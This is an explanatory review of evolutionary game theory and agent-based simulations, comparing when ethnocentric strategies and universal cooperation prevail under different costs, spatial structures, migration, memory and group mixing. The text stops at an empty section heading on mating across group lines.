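# When agents cooperate with everyone and not only with their own group: conditions in evolutionary and agent-based models

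## The standard model and three meanings of universal cooperation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what the others do. Cooperation is one of its central problems. An agent that helps others makes them better off and itself worse off, so natural selection, or imitation of whoever does well, should eliminate the helpers. Several mechanisms can sustain cooperation anyway, but under one of them agents help members of their own group and refuse everyone else. In many agent-based models, which are simulations of many individual decision-makers following simple rules, agents of this kind take over the population. Under some conditions, however, agents also help members of other groups and this behaviour persists. Researchers can use the models to state those conditions fairly exactly.

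Most of the models use the donation game, a one-move exchange in which an agent can give another agent a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c. When two agents each decide whether to help the other, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two helpers earn b − c each, two refusers earn nothing, and a refuser who meets a helper gains b while the helper loses c. Whatever its partner does, an agent is better off by c if it refuses. Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that a population of helpers has the highest average fitness and a population of refusers the lowest, yet refusers do better than helpers in any mixed population. Selection therefore lowers average fitness until no helpers remain.

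A tag is a visible trait, such as a colour, that shows which group an agent belongs to and has no other effect. An agent's in-group is all agents that share its tag, and its out-group is all other agents. An agent that can see tags decides separately whether to cooperate with in-group and out-group partners, which gives four possible strategies.

| Strategy | Towards the same tag | Towards another tag | Other names |
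|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses | parochial, intra-tag cooperator |
| Unconditional universal cooperator | helps | helps | humanitarian, altruist |
| Selfish | refuses | refuses | egoist, defector |
| Traitorous | refuses | helps | cosmopolitan, extra-tag cooperator |

*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) uses "cosmopolitan" for agents that help outsiders and refuse to help their own kind, although the word suggests someone who helps everybody.

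### One round of Hammond and Axelrod's simulation

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod wrote the simulation that much later work copies, extends or attacks, and published it in 2006 as *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*. It takes place on a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose opposite edges join, so that every square has four neighbours. A square holds at most one agent, and agents never move. There are four tags, and the grid starts out empty. A round runs as follows:

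1. One new agent, with a random tag and a random strategy, appears on a random empty square. Every agent's chance of reproducing returns to its base value of 12%.
2. Each agent plays the donation game once with each of its neighbours. Helping takes 1 percentage point off the helper's chance of reproducing and adds 3 points to the recipient's.
3. In random order, each agent reproduces with whatever chance it now has, provided that a neighbouring square is free. The offspring occupies that square and inherits its parent's tag and strategy, except that each trait mutates with probability 0.5%.
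4. Each agent dies with probability 10%.

A run lasts 2,000 rounds. If an agent with three neighbours and one free square beside it helps them all and they all help one another and the agent, its chance of reproducing rises to 18%. If they all refuse, it stays at 12%, a little above the death rate. If the agent helps and its neighbours refuse, it falls to 9%, and a lineage in that position shrinks.

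Over the last hundred rounds, 76% of Hammond and Axelrod's agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and 74% of all acts were cooperative. Fifty repeat runs of the same rules ended after 1,000 rounds with 73% ethnocentric agents, 17% unconditional universal cooperators, 8% selfish agents and 2% traitorous ones. Halving or doubling the size of the grid, the number of tags or the length of the run made little difference. De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) also reproduced the pattern in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, with universal cooperators flourishing briefly before ethnocentric agents take over.

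A population can have a high overall rate of cooperation, such as the 74% that Hammond and Axelrod found, while its groups hardly help each other. In runs at the standard settings, about a fifth of all links between neighbours join agents with different tags. From the shares given above, about 90% of agents help their in-group and 19% help the out-group. If every strategy has its proportional share of the links, the expected rate of cooperation is 0.8 × 0.9 plus 0.2 × 0.19, or about 76%, close to the 74% observed. By this rough estimate, only one cooperative act in twenty is between agents with different tags.

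### Why ethnocentric agents win on the grid

Offspring settle next to their parents and agents never move, so an agent spends its life among relatives. If relatives are defined as agents descended from the same immigrant, 71% of links between neighbours join relatives with the same tag. A neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time, and a relative has the same tag 95% of the time. Parent and child share a tag 99.5% of the time. The tag therefore works rather like a family surname. Relatives mostly have the same strategy too, so an agent that helps others with its tag usually has neighbours that help it.

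Unconditional universal cooperators do better than selfish agents because they, too, are surrounded by relatives. But about a quarter of their help goes to non-relatives, compared with roughly a ninth for ethnocentric agents, whose selectivity makes them fail to help only one relative in twenty. Ethnocentric agents win because they direct help slightly better towards their own lineage.

An experiment with the model supports this. When some agents can see descent directly and help only relatives, whatever their colour, these kin discriminators take 76% of the population and the ethnocentric share drops to 16%. Favouritism by colour does well on the grid as long as agents have no more accurate guide to descent. It does less well when colour becomes a poor guide, for example when tags mutate often or agents misread them.

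Hammond and Axelrod emphasize free-riding, in which agents take help and give none. When a cluster of selfish agents borders a cluster of ethnocentric agents of another colour, both compete for the same empty squares. The selfish agents get no help from either cluster, so their chance of reproducing stays at 12%. The ethnocentric agents help one another, so they reproduce more often and fill the empty squares.

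This explains why selfish agents lose to ethnocentric ones, but it cannot explain why universal cooperators do, because universal cooperators also beat selfish agents. In runs with only those two strategies, universal cooperators ended with 1,517 agents on average and selfish agents with 143. A selfish agent in a helpful neighbourhood soon has selfish offspring beside it, and they do not help one another, so selfishness limits its own growth even without tags. Universal cooperators lose at their borders with ethnocentric agents of another colour. There the ethnocentric agent gains 3 points and the universal cooperator loses 1, a gap of 4 points between two agents that compete for the same squares.

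Under the same rules of neighbourhood and local birth, about 80% of agents on the grid cooperate without tags, compared with 74% with them. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, also reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. Cooperation evolves because the local structure produces what modellers call assortment, the tendency of similar agents to meet more often than they would by chance. Tags then let agents withhold some of that cooperation.

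### What refusing outsiders saves and what it loses

A simple piece of accounting makes it easier to compare this model with others. It is a simplification, and the places where it breaks down matter, but it fixes attention on the right quantities. Consider a single out-group partner. A universal cooperator pays c to help this partner, and an ethnocentric agent keeps c. Universal cooperation can then pay only if refusal has a price later on. Let r be the probability that refusing an outsider loses the agent a later act of help worth b. The expected loss is r times b, and universal cooperation pays when

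r × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third.

About 20% of links are out-group, so an agent with four neighbours has 0.8 out-group partners on average and saves 0.8 points a round. However, it cannot use the saving, because it has no empty site for an offspring. Much of the grid is empty at any moment, and the average agent has about 2.7 neighbours, so it saves just over half a point. That is small compared with the base rate of 12, but agents gain it every round and pass the habit on to their offspring.

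In Hammond and Axelrod's model, r is close to zero. Agents have no memory or reputations, so neighbours cannot respond to a past refusal. Only kinship could make refusal costly. Some agents of another colour are relatives whose tag has mutated, and a lineage that refuses other colours is refused by these relatives in return. Such relatives make up 3.5% of all links, or roughly 17% of out-group links. If one takes the 17% as r, then r × b is about 0.5, half the cost of helping, which agrees with the simulation.

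Nowak showed that several different routes to cooperation follow a rule of the same form as this inequality. Help between relatives can evolve if relatedness, the probability of sharing a gene, exceeds c/b. Direct reciprocity, in which agents who may meet again help each other, requires the probability w of another encounter to exceed c/b. Indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others, requires the probability q of knowing someone's reputation to exceed c/b. In the accounting above, r can stand for any of these probabilities or a mixture of them.

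In Nowak's analysis of the two kinds of reciprocity, a w above c/b is enough for an established population of cooperators to keep out a few defectors, but not to get cooperation started. For cooperators to prevail from more than half of the possible starting mixtures, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed (2 − w)/w. For a single cooperator among defectors to have better odds of taking over than a neutral mutant, b/c must exceed (3 − 2w)/w, assuming that the game has only a weak effect on reproduction. At b = 3 and c = 1, these three conditions require w to be above one third, one half and three fifths, respectively. A model that starts with few universal cooperators will therefore usually need a w higher than one third.

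Nowak derived these values for cooperators facing plain defectors, and the simplification applies them to universal cooperators facing ethnocentric agents. It also assumes that an agent who refuses to help loses at most one later act of help, when a lasting grudge or a bad reputation could lose it many. Finally, it omits competition for space, which works against universal cooperation. On a grid with limited room, the 3 points given to an outsider help a rival for the same free squares, so an agent at a border loses more than c by helping.

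### Unconditional help, tag-blind reciprocity and the shared good

Papers that report the evolution of "universal" cooperation, or the decline of ethnocentrism, describe at least three different outcomes. These differ in what agents do, what agents need to know, and who ends up without help.

The most literal meaning of universal cooperation is unconditional help, known as the humanitarian strategy in the four-strategy scheme. An agent using this strategy doesn't need memory or the ability to see tags. It has no defence against agents that refuse to help it, because it keeps helping them. In the donation game, the strategy can survive only if something other than the agent's own behaviour, such as living among relatives, directs help back to it.

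Zhang and colleagues report that unconditional cooperators win over ethnocentric ones in populations with many different tags, a low cost of helping and empty sites that are at most moderately clustered. But their agents imitate successful partners instead of breeding, and they play the Snowdrift game. In this game, two drivers are blocked by snow and each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck. An unconditional cooperator who meets an ethnocentric outsider therefore earns b − c, while an ethnocentric agent in the same place gets nothing. This removes much of the penalty that the donation game puts on generosity, so the result does not automatically carry over to Hammond and Axelrod's grid.

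Tag-blind reciprocity is a more guarded form of cooperation, in which an agent ignores group membership and treats each partner according to that partner's own past conduct. De and colleagues added agents of this kind to Hammond and Axelrod's model. Each agent inherits one of two ways of seeing others. Some look only at the group, and respond to a stranger according to their last encounter with anyone from that group. Others look only at the individual, and remember what that particular agent did to them. Either sort may always help, always refuse, play tit-for-tat (copy the last move) or play its reverse. A tit-for-tat player who tracks individuals will cooperate with a cooperative outsider and refuse a member of its own group who has cheated it. This strategy is universal in the sense that it ignores tags, but it does not help everyone.

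Such an agent needs a good chance of meeting the same partner again. If that chance is 0.9, two partners can expect ten rounds together. At b = 3 and c = 1, two tit-for-tat players each earn 20 points over those rounds, whereas a constant refuser gets 3 points from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Nowak notes that a single accidental refusal sets off a long sequence of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. A more forgiving variant does better by still helping after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which at these payoffs means forgiving two refusals in three.

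The remaining outcome concerns a good shared by all groups. In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) model two groups of four agents. Each agent can contribute 1 unit to a fund that yields 2 units split among its own group, contribute it to a fund that yields 3 units split among all eight agents, or contribute nothing. A contributor gets back 0.5 units from the group fund or 0.375 from the common fund, and so loses by contributing to either. The common fund returns less to the contributor but creates more in total.

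The loss has to be made up elsewhere, and in this model that happens in a later stage, when agents meet in pairs and may help each other. Universalist contributors help only each other, refusing both free-riders and the parochial contributors who paid into their own group's fund. When Gross and colleagues let other strategies compete, strategies that helped only one kind of contributor did better than those that helped every kind. "Universal" here refers only to who benefits from the fund, since the private help that supports it is highly selective.

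Since the three outcomes have different costs and need different information, the same change can make one more likely and another less likely. More contact with outsiders is the clearest example. Each additional out-group partner costs an unconditional cooperator another c. If four equally large groups mixed completely, three links in four would be out-group, and an ethnocentric agent with four neighbours would save 3 points a round instead of 0.8.

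The tag-blind reciprocator is much less exposed to exploitation, because it stops helping as soon as a partner fails to help. De and colleagues accordingly find that when agents move about the grid, selection shifts towards those who judge individuals, most of whom play tit-for-tat, and not towards unconditional helpers. But too much movement breaks up the repeated meetings that reciprocity depends on, and in their model cooperation collapses when more than about one agent in ten moves each round.

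A universalist contributor gives up one unit however many outsiders there are, and contact with outsiders increases the number of people who have a reason to reward the contributor. Gross and colleagues found that universalists came to dominate when contact between groups was frequent and the benefit of help was large. When the benefit was small, frequent contact let free-riders take over, though parochial cooperation would have survived if the groups had had no contact.

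Reputation can also favour one outcome over another. Eric Schnell and Michael Muthukrishna modelled agents who can defect, cooperate within their group or cooperate more widely, and who then receive help according to their reputation. They concluded that reputation alone was not enough to stabilise large-scale cooperation. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) objected in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* that agents in this model exchange help only within their own group, so outsiders cannot reward them. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) answered in *Reply to Gross et al* that they had built the model that way on purpose, since a local group consists of the people one deals with most. They granted that larger-scale cooperation would be more stable if individuals met many outsiders more often than they met their own group.

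## Empty space and the cost of helping

Hammond and Axelrod's grid starts empty, and for the first few hundred rounds universal cooperators do about as well as ethnocentric agents. Across fifty runs, universal cooperators had a statistically clear early lead in 16, ethnocentric agents had one in another 16, and neither did in the remaining 18. In one run the universal cooperators kept their lead from round 111 to round 350. On average the two strategies diverged at about round 300, and all fifty runs ended with a large ethnocentric majority.

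Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev (2009), in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, found that the population stops growing at just under 1,600 agents, when the grid is full. As the grid fills, the share of meetings between agents with different tags rises and then levels off. Before that, small clusters of relatives grow in open space and seldom touch. Universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents treat neighbours with their own tag identically, so neither strategy has much of an advantage until clusters meet.

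Which strategy leads early is therefore mostly a matter of luck. When the first twenty immigrants were all universal cooperators, they built a large lead over the first 200 rounds. Twenty such immigrants in rounds 101 to 120 made hardly any difference, because other lineages had already settled. In both cases ethnocentric agents dominated by about round 300. Open space only delays their takeover, at least at the standard settings. With a low birth rate and a high death rate, the population would level off while the grid was still sparse, and clusters might rarely meet. Kaznatcheev and Shultz raise this possibility in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It* but leave it for later work.

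### Do ethnocentric agents win by exploitation or by containing free-riders?

Two rival hypotheses explain why universal cooperators fall behind once clusters meet. The exploitation hypothesis, already described, is that they lose to ethnocentric agents at the borders between them. The free-rider hypothesis is that ethnocentric agents might be better at limiting the spread of selfish agents, because universal cooperators help selfish neighbours of another colour and ethnocentric agents do not. Both hypotheses predict that ethnocentric agents take over when the grid fills, so the timing cannot decide between them.

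Shultz and colleagues first looked at how the numbers of each strategy moved together after round 300. The correlation between ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators was −0.992. It did not change after controlling for the number of selfish agents, and was still −0.764 after controlling for the number of traitorous ones. The researchers took this as support for exploitation, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because once the population has stopped growing and two strategies make up about nine tenths of it, a gain for one has to be mostly a loss for the other, whatever the cause.

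Their other test, which removed strategies from the simulation, is more convincing. A later repetition with ten runs for each combination gave these average numbers of agents.

| Strategies allowed | Universal cooperators | Ethnocentric | Selfish | Traitorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 229 | 1,183 | 123 | 47 |
| No ethnocentric agents | 1,368 | – | 115 | 150 |
| No universal cooperators | – | 1,395 | 139 | 32 |
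| Only universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents | 257 | 1,369 | – | – |
| Universal cooperators alone | 1,707 | – | – | – |
| Ethnocentric agents alone | – | 1,615 | – | – |

When ethnocentric agents are absent, universal cooperators do almost as well as ethnocentric agents do when universal cooperators are absent, and they hold selfish agents to a similar number. Ethnocentric agents still outnumber universal cooperators by more than five to one when there are no free-riders of any kind on the grid, so free-riders are not needed to explain the result. A population of only universal cooperators is slightly larger than one of only ethnocentric agents, because its members also help agents of other colours.

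Kaznatcheev and Shultz later qualified the exploitation hypothesis. They ran the simulation with and without tags, and with offspring placed either beside their parents or at random. When offspring were placed at random, cooperation never spread, even with tags. When offspring stayed close, cooperation rose equally fast with and without tags until about round 300. After that, it persisted with tags but declined without them unless the cost of helping was low. Ethnocentric agents cannot have caused this decline, because the version without tags had none.

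They conclude that universal cooperators lose ground in a crowded world because they cannot maintain their numbers, while ethnocentric agents maintain theirs partly by exploiting the universal cooperators' help. This matters little at the standard payoffs, where universal cooperators hold their own against selfish agents and lose ground because ethnocentric agents exploit them. When helping costs more, they lose ground to selfish agents as well.

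### Expensive help favours those who refuse everyone

Doubling the cost c raises the relatedness r needed to satisfy r × b > c from one third to two thirds. A higher cost should therefore hurt universal cooperators more than ethnocentric agents, who mostly help relatives.

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, ran the model with and without visible tags, at two costs of helping. Doubling the cost cut cooperation from 74% of acts to 56% when agents could see tags, and from 75% to 14% when they could not. At the doubled cost, cooperation was therefore much more common with visible tags, whereas *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that groups reduce cooperation.

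Agents that help at least their own group still made up half or more of the population at costs of up to 47% of the benefit without tags, and up to 78% with tags. Between these two values, most agents cooperate only if they can tell groups apart.

Doubling the cost of helping also lowers the ethnocentric share, from 76% to 62%. The share of all agents that help at least their own group falls from 89% to 68%, and unconditional universal cooperators fall from about 13% of the population to about 6%. Even among agents that help their own group, the proportion of universal cooperators drops from about one in seven to one in eleven. Meanwhile, selfish and traitorous agents grow from 11% of the population to 32%. Agents that refuse to help their own group account for nearly all of the replacement of ethnocentric agents, so a falling ethnocentric share does not by itself show a move towards universal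 cooperation.

Weaker local structure has a similar effect. When half of all meetings were with random agents instead of neighbours, cooperation fell to 58% with tags and 44% without them. Agents then meet outsiders more often but have no added reason to help them.

The size of the payoffs may matter as well as the ratio of cost to benefit. Other runs kept the cost at 1 and lowered the benefit to 1.5, which gives the same ratio as Hammond and Axelrod's doubled cost. Selfish agents did better than usual but did not dominate, even when universal cooperators were the only helpers. Relative to the base birth rate of 12%, the payoffs were half as large as in Hammond and Axelrod's doubled-cost runs, so selection against helpers was probably weaker.

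For universal cooperators to win on the standard grid, the benefit b would have to be about six times the cost c if relatedness r is about 0.17, the rough value for out-group neighbours who are really relatives with a mutated tag. Competition for space pushes the requirement higher. In the original simulation, halving the cost brought the ratio to exactly six, and the distribution of strategies did not change much. Lower costs bring universal cooperators closer to winning, but no setting in this range is enough.

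### A price on telling groups apart

Kaznatcheev (2010), in *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism*, found a small change that does reverse the outcome. Agents that always help or always refuse can ignore their partner's tag, but ethnocentric and traitorous agents must notice it and choose between two responses. Kaznatcheev assumed that this ability uses energy, so he subtracted an amount k from the chance of reproducing for both of these strategies at the start of every round. His other settings were close to the standard ones, with a 10% base chance of reproducing, a benefit of 2.5 points and a cost of 1 point.

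The grid held about 200 universal cooperators at fees up to 0.35 points. They overtook ethnocentric agents at a fee of 0.4 to 0.45 points, less than half the cost of one act of help, and numbered about 1,000 at 0.7 points and above. This tipping point makes sense because an ethnocentric agent on the standard grid saves only just over half a point a round by refusing outsiders, and a fee of 0.4 points takes away most of that saving.

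Here universal cooperators replace ethnocentric agents, but the share of cooperative acts falls from about 95.5% to 91.5%. Selfish agents did about five times better at a fee of 0.7 points than at 0.2. Kaznatcheev concludes that ethnocentric agents are better at suppressing free-riders, though this isn't why they beat universal cooperators. The runs with restricted strategies showed no such difference, but the benefit in those runs was 3 points instead of 2.5, and tags matter more when help is less productive.

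Cooperation was high throughout, probably because Kaznatcheev placed 80 agents on the grid at the start and added no more immigrants unless the population died out. With few newcomers, there are fewer small foreign clusters that ethnocentric agents would refuse to help. The four-point fall in cooperation therefore doesn't reliably show how help between groups changed. An ethnocentric population whose members rarely meet outsiders can reach 95% cooperation, and a population that helps every outsider it meets can score lower.

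### Permanently empty squares in the Snowdrift game

In the standard model, offspring can occupy empty squares. Zhang and colleagues instead made 30% of the squares on a 100 by 100 grid permanently uninhabitable and varied how these squares clustered. They measured clustering by q, the probability that a neighbour of an empty square is also empty. The empty squares are randomly placed at q = 0.3, more scattered than chance at q = 0.1, and in large blocks at q = 0.8. Agents have fewer neighbours when the empty squares are scattered, with an average of about 2.5 at q = 0.1 and about 3.7 at q = 0.8.

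Each agent plays the Snowdrift game with its neighbours, then copies the strategy of the neighbour with the highest total payoff. Agents are not born and do not die, so helping a neighbour does not help it take a square that the helper's offspring could have used.

In this game, two helpers share the cost and get b − c/2 each, while a lone helper still gets b − c. At b = 3 and c = 1, a universal cooperator that meets an ethnocentric outsider earns 2 and the outsider earns 3. The gap is 1 point, compared with 4 in the donation game.

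Zhang and colleagues measure the cost of helping by r = c/(2b − c), which is unrelated to the r in the earlier inequality. At r = 0.1 the cost is about 18% of the benefit, and at r = 0.5 it is two thirds. With two tags and scattered empty squares, universal cooperators survive alongside ethnocentric agents as long as r is below 0.5, but outnumber them only when help is free. At r = 0.3, both strategies form large clusters that still exist after 20,000 rounds. With two tags and empty squares grouped in blocks, universal cooperators nearly disappear as soon as help costs anything, and ethnocentric agents share the grid with selfish ones.

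With eight tags, scattered empty squares and r = 0.1, universal cooperators made up close to 90% of the population. They stayed ahead up to q = 0.3, coexisted with ethnocentric agents at q = 0.6 and almost vanished at q = 0.8. With two or four tags, they never outnumbered all the other strategies at this cost. Universal cooperators still won when the grid began with four or five times as many selfish agents.

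A plausible reason for the effect of tags is that ethnocentric agents on a grid with eight colours meet more ethnocentric agents of other colours and earn nothing from these meetings. More tags do not help universal cooperators in general, however. Zhang and colleagues analysed a large population without spatial structure, in which payoffs have only a weak influence on who copies whom. The long-run share of universal cooperators then differs from one quarter by an amount proportional to 2b − 3c, and that of ethnocentric agents by an amount proportional to 2b + c − 4c/K, where K is the number of tags. Ethnocentric agents therefore always have the larger share, and the gap, which is proportional to 4c(1 − 1/K), grows with the number of tags.

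The advantage on the grid also depends on a low cost of helping. At r = 0.5, where the cost is two thirds of the benefit, ethnocentric agents dominated with two, four and eight tags and at every degree of clustering. Cooperation without tags fell to 14% at the same ratio in Hammond and Axelrod's runs. At r = 0.9, with two tags and moderately clustered empty squares, about a quarter of the population helped agents with the other tag but refused those with their own, and coexisted with ethnocentric agents.

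## Migration and mating across groups

Groups in a tag model can mix when agents meet partners from anywhere, move away from their birthplace, or have offspring with members of other groups. Any such mixing breaks up the local clusters of relatives that give ethnocentric agents an advantage, but it does not by itself give agents a reason to help outsiders.

In runs without a grid, agents keep Hammond and Axelrod's payoffs, tags and strategies, but they meet random members of the whole population, and births become rarer as the population nears 2,500. With four tags and four meetings a round, 86% of agents end up helping no one and 1% help everyone. An agent's partners respond only to its tag, so its strategy affects only how much it gives up by helping, not how much help it receives. If all tags are equally common, the average amount given up per round predicts the order in which the strategies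 finish.

| Strategy | Points spent, four tags | Share, four tags | Points spent, two tags | Share, two tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 86% | 0 | 89% |
| Ethnocentric | 1 | 10% | 2 | 5% |
| Traitorous | 3 | 3% | 2 | 5% |
| Universal cooperator | 4 | 1% | 4 | 1% |

With two tags, ethnocentric and traitorous agents help equally often and do equally well. So in a fully mixed population, ethnocentric agents do better than universal cooperators only because they help less often.

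Partial mixing does not favour universal cooperators either. On the grid, the ethnocentric share peaks at 77% when each agent has six neighbours and falls to 48% at sixteen, where selfish agents are just as common. On a ring, where agents are linked to those nearest them, a little mixing even helps ethnocentric agents. If 5% of the links lead to random agents instead, ethnocentric agents remain the most common type with up to twenty neighbours, compared with twelve when all links are local and four when all are random.

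A mere preference for partners with the same tag also makes little difference. With four tags, raising the weight on in-group partners from 3 to 10 lowers the ethnocentric share from 16% to 11%, because agents meet their own group more often and so give more help to selfish agents with the same tag. With a hundred tags, each tag is rare enough to mark something close to a family, and at a weight of 99 the ethnocentric share rises to 37% and the share of universal cooperators to 20%.

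### Moving agents that remember individuals

The agents in those runs have no memory. De and colleagues' agents, described earlier, can remember how groups or individuals last behaved. In every round, each agent also moves to a random empty square with probability m. The payoffs and death rate are the same as Hammond and Axelrod's. De and colleagues varied m from 0 to 0.08 and averaged 100 runs of 30,000 rounds for each value.

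When nobody moves, 75% of agents judge groups, and most of these help their in-group and refuse outsiders. Above m = 0.02, about 80% judge individuals, and about 70% of those play tit-for-tat. The majority, about 56% of the population, therefore reciprocate regardless of group tag rather than cooperate unconditionally with everyone. Another quarter judge individuals but always help, always refuse or do the opposite of what their partner last did. The 80% share does not measure how much agents help, because it includes agents that refuse everybody.

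A little movement has a surprisingly large effect. With a 10% death rate, only about 15% of agents ever move when m is 0.02. But a mover's offspring settle beside it, so one move can start a family of one colour in the territory of another. De and colleagues measured clustering by how often a square and two of its neighbours all held agents with the same tag. This clustering fell as m rose. With less clustering, agents that judge groups meet their own group less often. They also meet more varied members of each group, so one member's last move is a poor guide to the next member's.

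Movement does much less harm to memory of individuals. Two neighbours meet again if both survive and neither moves, which has a probability of (0.9 × (1 − m))². This is 0.81 without movement, 0.78 at m = 0.02 and 0.69 at m = 0.08. All three values exceed 0.6, the strictest of Nowak's thresholds for direct reciprocity at these payoffs. Reciprocators are most likely to meet again when nobody moves, yet they lose there. This is probably because a tag is then a good guide from the first meeting, when a tit-for-tat player knows nothing about its partner.

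At m = 0.1, the mobility above which cooperation collapses, the same formula still gives a probability of 0.66, so the loss of repeated meetings can't fully explain the collapse. Movement also scatters relatives, and it brings selfish agents to new partners who have no record of them and will help them once. De and colleagues left such high mobility out of their main runs because they considered it unrepresentative of any stable society. Their result therefore holds for mobility between roughly 2% and 10% a round. Within that range, grids that began with heavy clustering of either kind of agent ended the same way, so the result does not depend on the starting state.

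De and colleagues also looked for the pattern in data on the 50 US states. They counted a state as mobile if few of its residents were born there. Mobility correlated at 0.61 with interest in other countries' cultures, at −0.65 with the view that Americans should always buy American products, and at −0.58 with support for restricting imports. It correlated more weakly, at 0.32, with openness as a personality trait.

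This is weak support for the model. The figures are simple correlations between state averages, and mobile states may also differ in income, education or the share of people who live in cities. Curious people may be more willing to move, in which case mobility would not cause the attitudes. Opinions on trade are also quite different from refusing to help a member of another group. Above all, none of the questions measures whether people in mobile states judge others more by their individual conduct, which the simulation predicts.

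### Where moving agents go

In De and colleagues' model, agents move at random. De and colleagues note that mobility might not reduce ethnocentrism if agents instead move mainly to live among their own group.

Memory matters as well as movement. Tarik Hadzibeganovic and C. Y. Xia built a tag model in which agents migrate. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, migration weakened ethnocentric agents only if they could travel far enough from their starting point. Immigration from outside weakened them further when more agents arrived at once, but they still prevailed under a variety of conditions. Only four strategies competed in that model. The comparison suggests that movement replaces ethnocentric agents in De and colleagues' model largely because another kind of selective helper is available, although the two models may differ in other ways that matter.

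Movement can also sort agents by tag. Computational Model Library's *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation* describes a spatial game with migration in which, over a wide range of settings, agents separate by tag and cooperate with others who share theirs. At other settings, the tags stay well mixed and agents cooperate mainly with those of a different tag. The two patterns alternate as the temptation to defect rises. Because agents still discriminate by tag in the mixed pattern, a high rate of cooperation between groups need not mean that universal cooperators have prevailed.

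*Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011) models agents that move in response to how their partners behave. The grid is half empty, and the agents have no tags. In each round, two neighbours play. If one helps and the other refuses, the helper can move to a nearby empty square and the refuser stays put. If both refuse, one of them, chosen at random, moves. After a number of games, agents tend to copy neighbours that have earned more.

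Wu and colleagues' agents know only how their last partner behaved, but this is enough for helpers to stay beside helpers and for refusers to end up alone. Cooperation survived over a much wider range of costs than it did without migration, even when agents could move to any empty square on the grid. However, agents had to play enough games between rounds of copying each other. When they played only a few, helpers had too little time to gather, and wandering refusers broke up the small clusters that did form.

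*Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) reports similar results for migration without tags. It cites an early conclusion by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar that mobility may seriously restrict the evolution of cooperation, but in its own model agents move to places where they expect to do better. When agents copied their best neighbour, cooperation could evolve in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent played only with those close by. When they copied others with a probability that depended on the difference in payoffs, full cooperation could arise however far they moved, provided they copied often enough.

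These models suggest that movement helps cooperation between groups when it brings agents together based on how they behave. Random movement helps only indirectly, by making tags less informative. *A network agent-based model of ethnocentrism and intergroup cooperation* follows a majority and a minority whose members change their social ties. In this model, measures that hinder contact between the groups also hinder mutual cooperation, and how much a difference in tags hinders forming a tie is among the strongest influences on which strategy dominates.

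### Short and long moves between groups

On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, agents are related mostly to members of their own group. If some offspring join a neighbouring group, members of different groups may be relatives too, and selection can then favour helping between groups for the same reason it favours helping within them. Long-distance migration does not have this effect, because it brings unrelated agents together.

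*The evolution of intergroup cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2023) models mathematically how offspring move between patches of land and between groups on the same patch. Each patch holds three groups of n members. Some offspring leave for a distant patch, and some of these die on the way. Offspring that stay may join another group on their patch. Those that stay form resident groups, and arrivals from elsewhere form incoming groups. Two groups can then jointly attack the third. If the attack succeeds, which happens with probability σ, the third group dies and both attacking groups survive. If it fails, both attacking groups die.

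Let V be the expected reproductive success of an agent if there is no attack, and V′ its success after a victory. Let R₁ be its relatedness to its own group, R₂ to the allied group and R₃ to the target. The joint attack is favoured when

[1 + (n − 1)R₁ + nR₂] × (σV′ − V) > nR₃ × V.

The left side is the net gain to the agent, its group and its allies, weighted by relatedness, and the right side is the loss to any relatives in the target group. If the target group contains no relatives, R₃ is zero and the condition becomes σV′ > V. Selection then favors an attack that would raise reproductive success by half if it succeeds more than two times in three. Relatedness between the allies no longer affects whether selection favors the attack, but it strengthens that selection when it does.

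When victory frees up places for the victors' offspring, selection favours an alliance in which two resident groups spare each other and remove an incoming one. It favours this alliance most if few offspring leave for distant patches and attacks usually succeed. But if hardly any offspring travel far, strangers stop arriving and the alliance is no longer useful. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that this kind of cooperation may not be stable. When victors gain extra offspring instead of extra places, more long-distance movement favours the alliance, because it sends the extra offspring away from relatives they would otherwise compete with.

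Short moves matter more when helpers give up more. In another version of the model, a failed attack kills the target and one of the two allies, and the other ally benefits. This sacrifice can evolve only between related groups. Rodrigues and colleagues found much stronger selection for it when 60% of the offspring that stayed in the patch changed groups than when 10% did. With three groups, these offspring would be spread evenly if two thirds of them changed groups, so at 60% a neighbouring group is almost as closely related to an agent as its own.

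In the model, relatedness can extend cooperation to a second group, but the two groups cooperate to eliminate a third. In the terms of the tag models, this is closer to ethnocentrism with a larger in-group than to universal cooperation. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that tolerance between neighbours could be a first step towards sharing food or information, as happens between some ant nests and between bonobo groups. Their equations cover only the tolerance and the joint attack.

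Models differ in how much movement between groups it takes to undo the effects of group structure. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, dispersal rates of up to 0.5 between groups hardly changed the generosity of offers, although offers in a fully mixed population came much closer to the selfish prediction. This result is about overall generosity and does not show whether agents treated outsiders as well as their own group.

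### Mating across group lines

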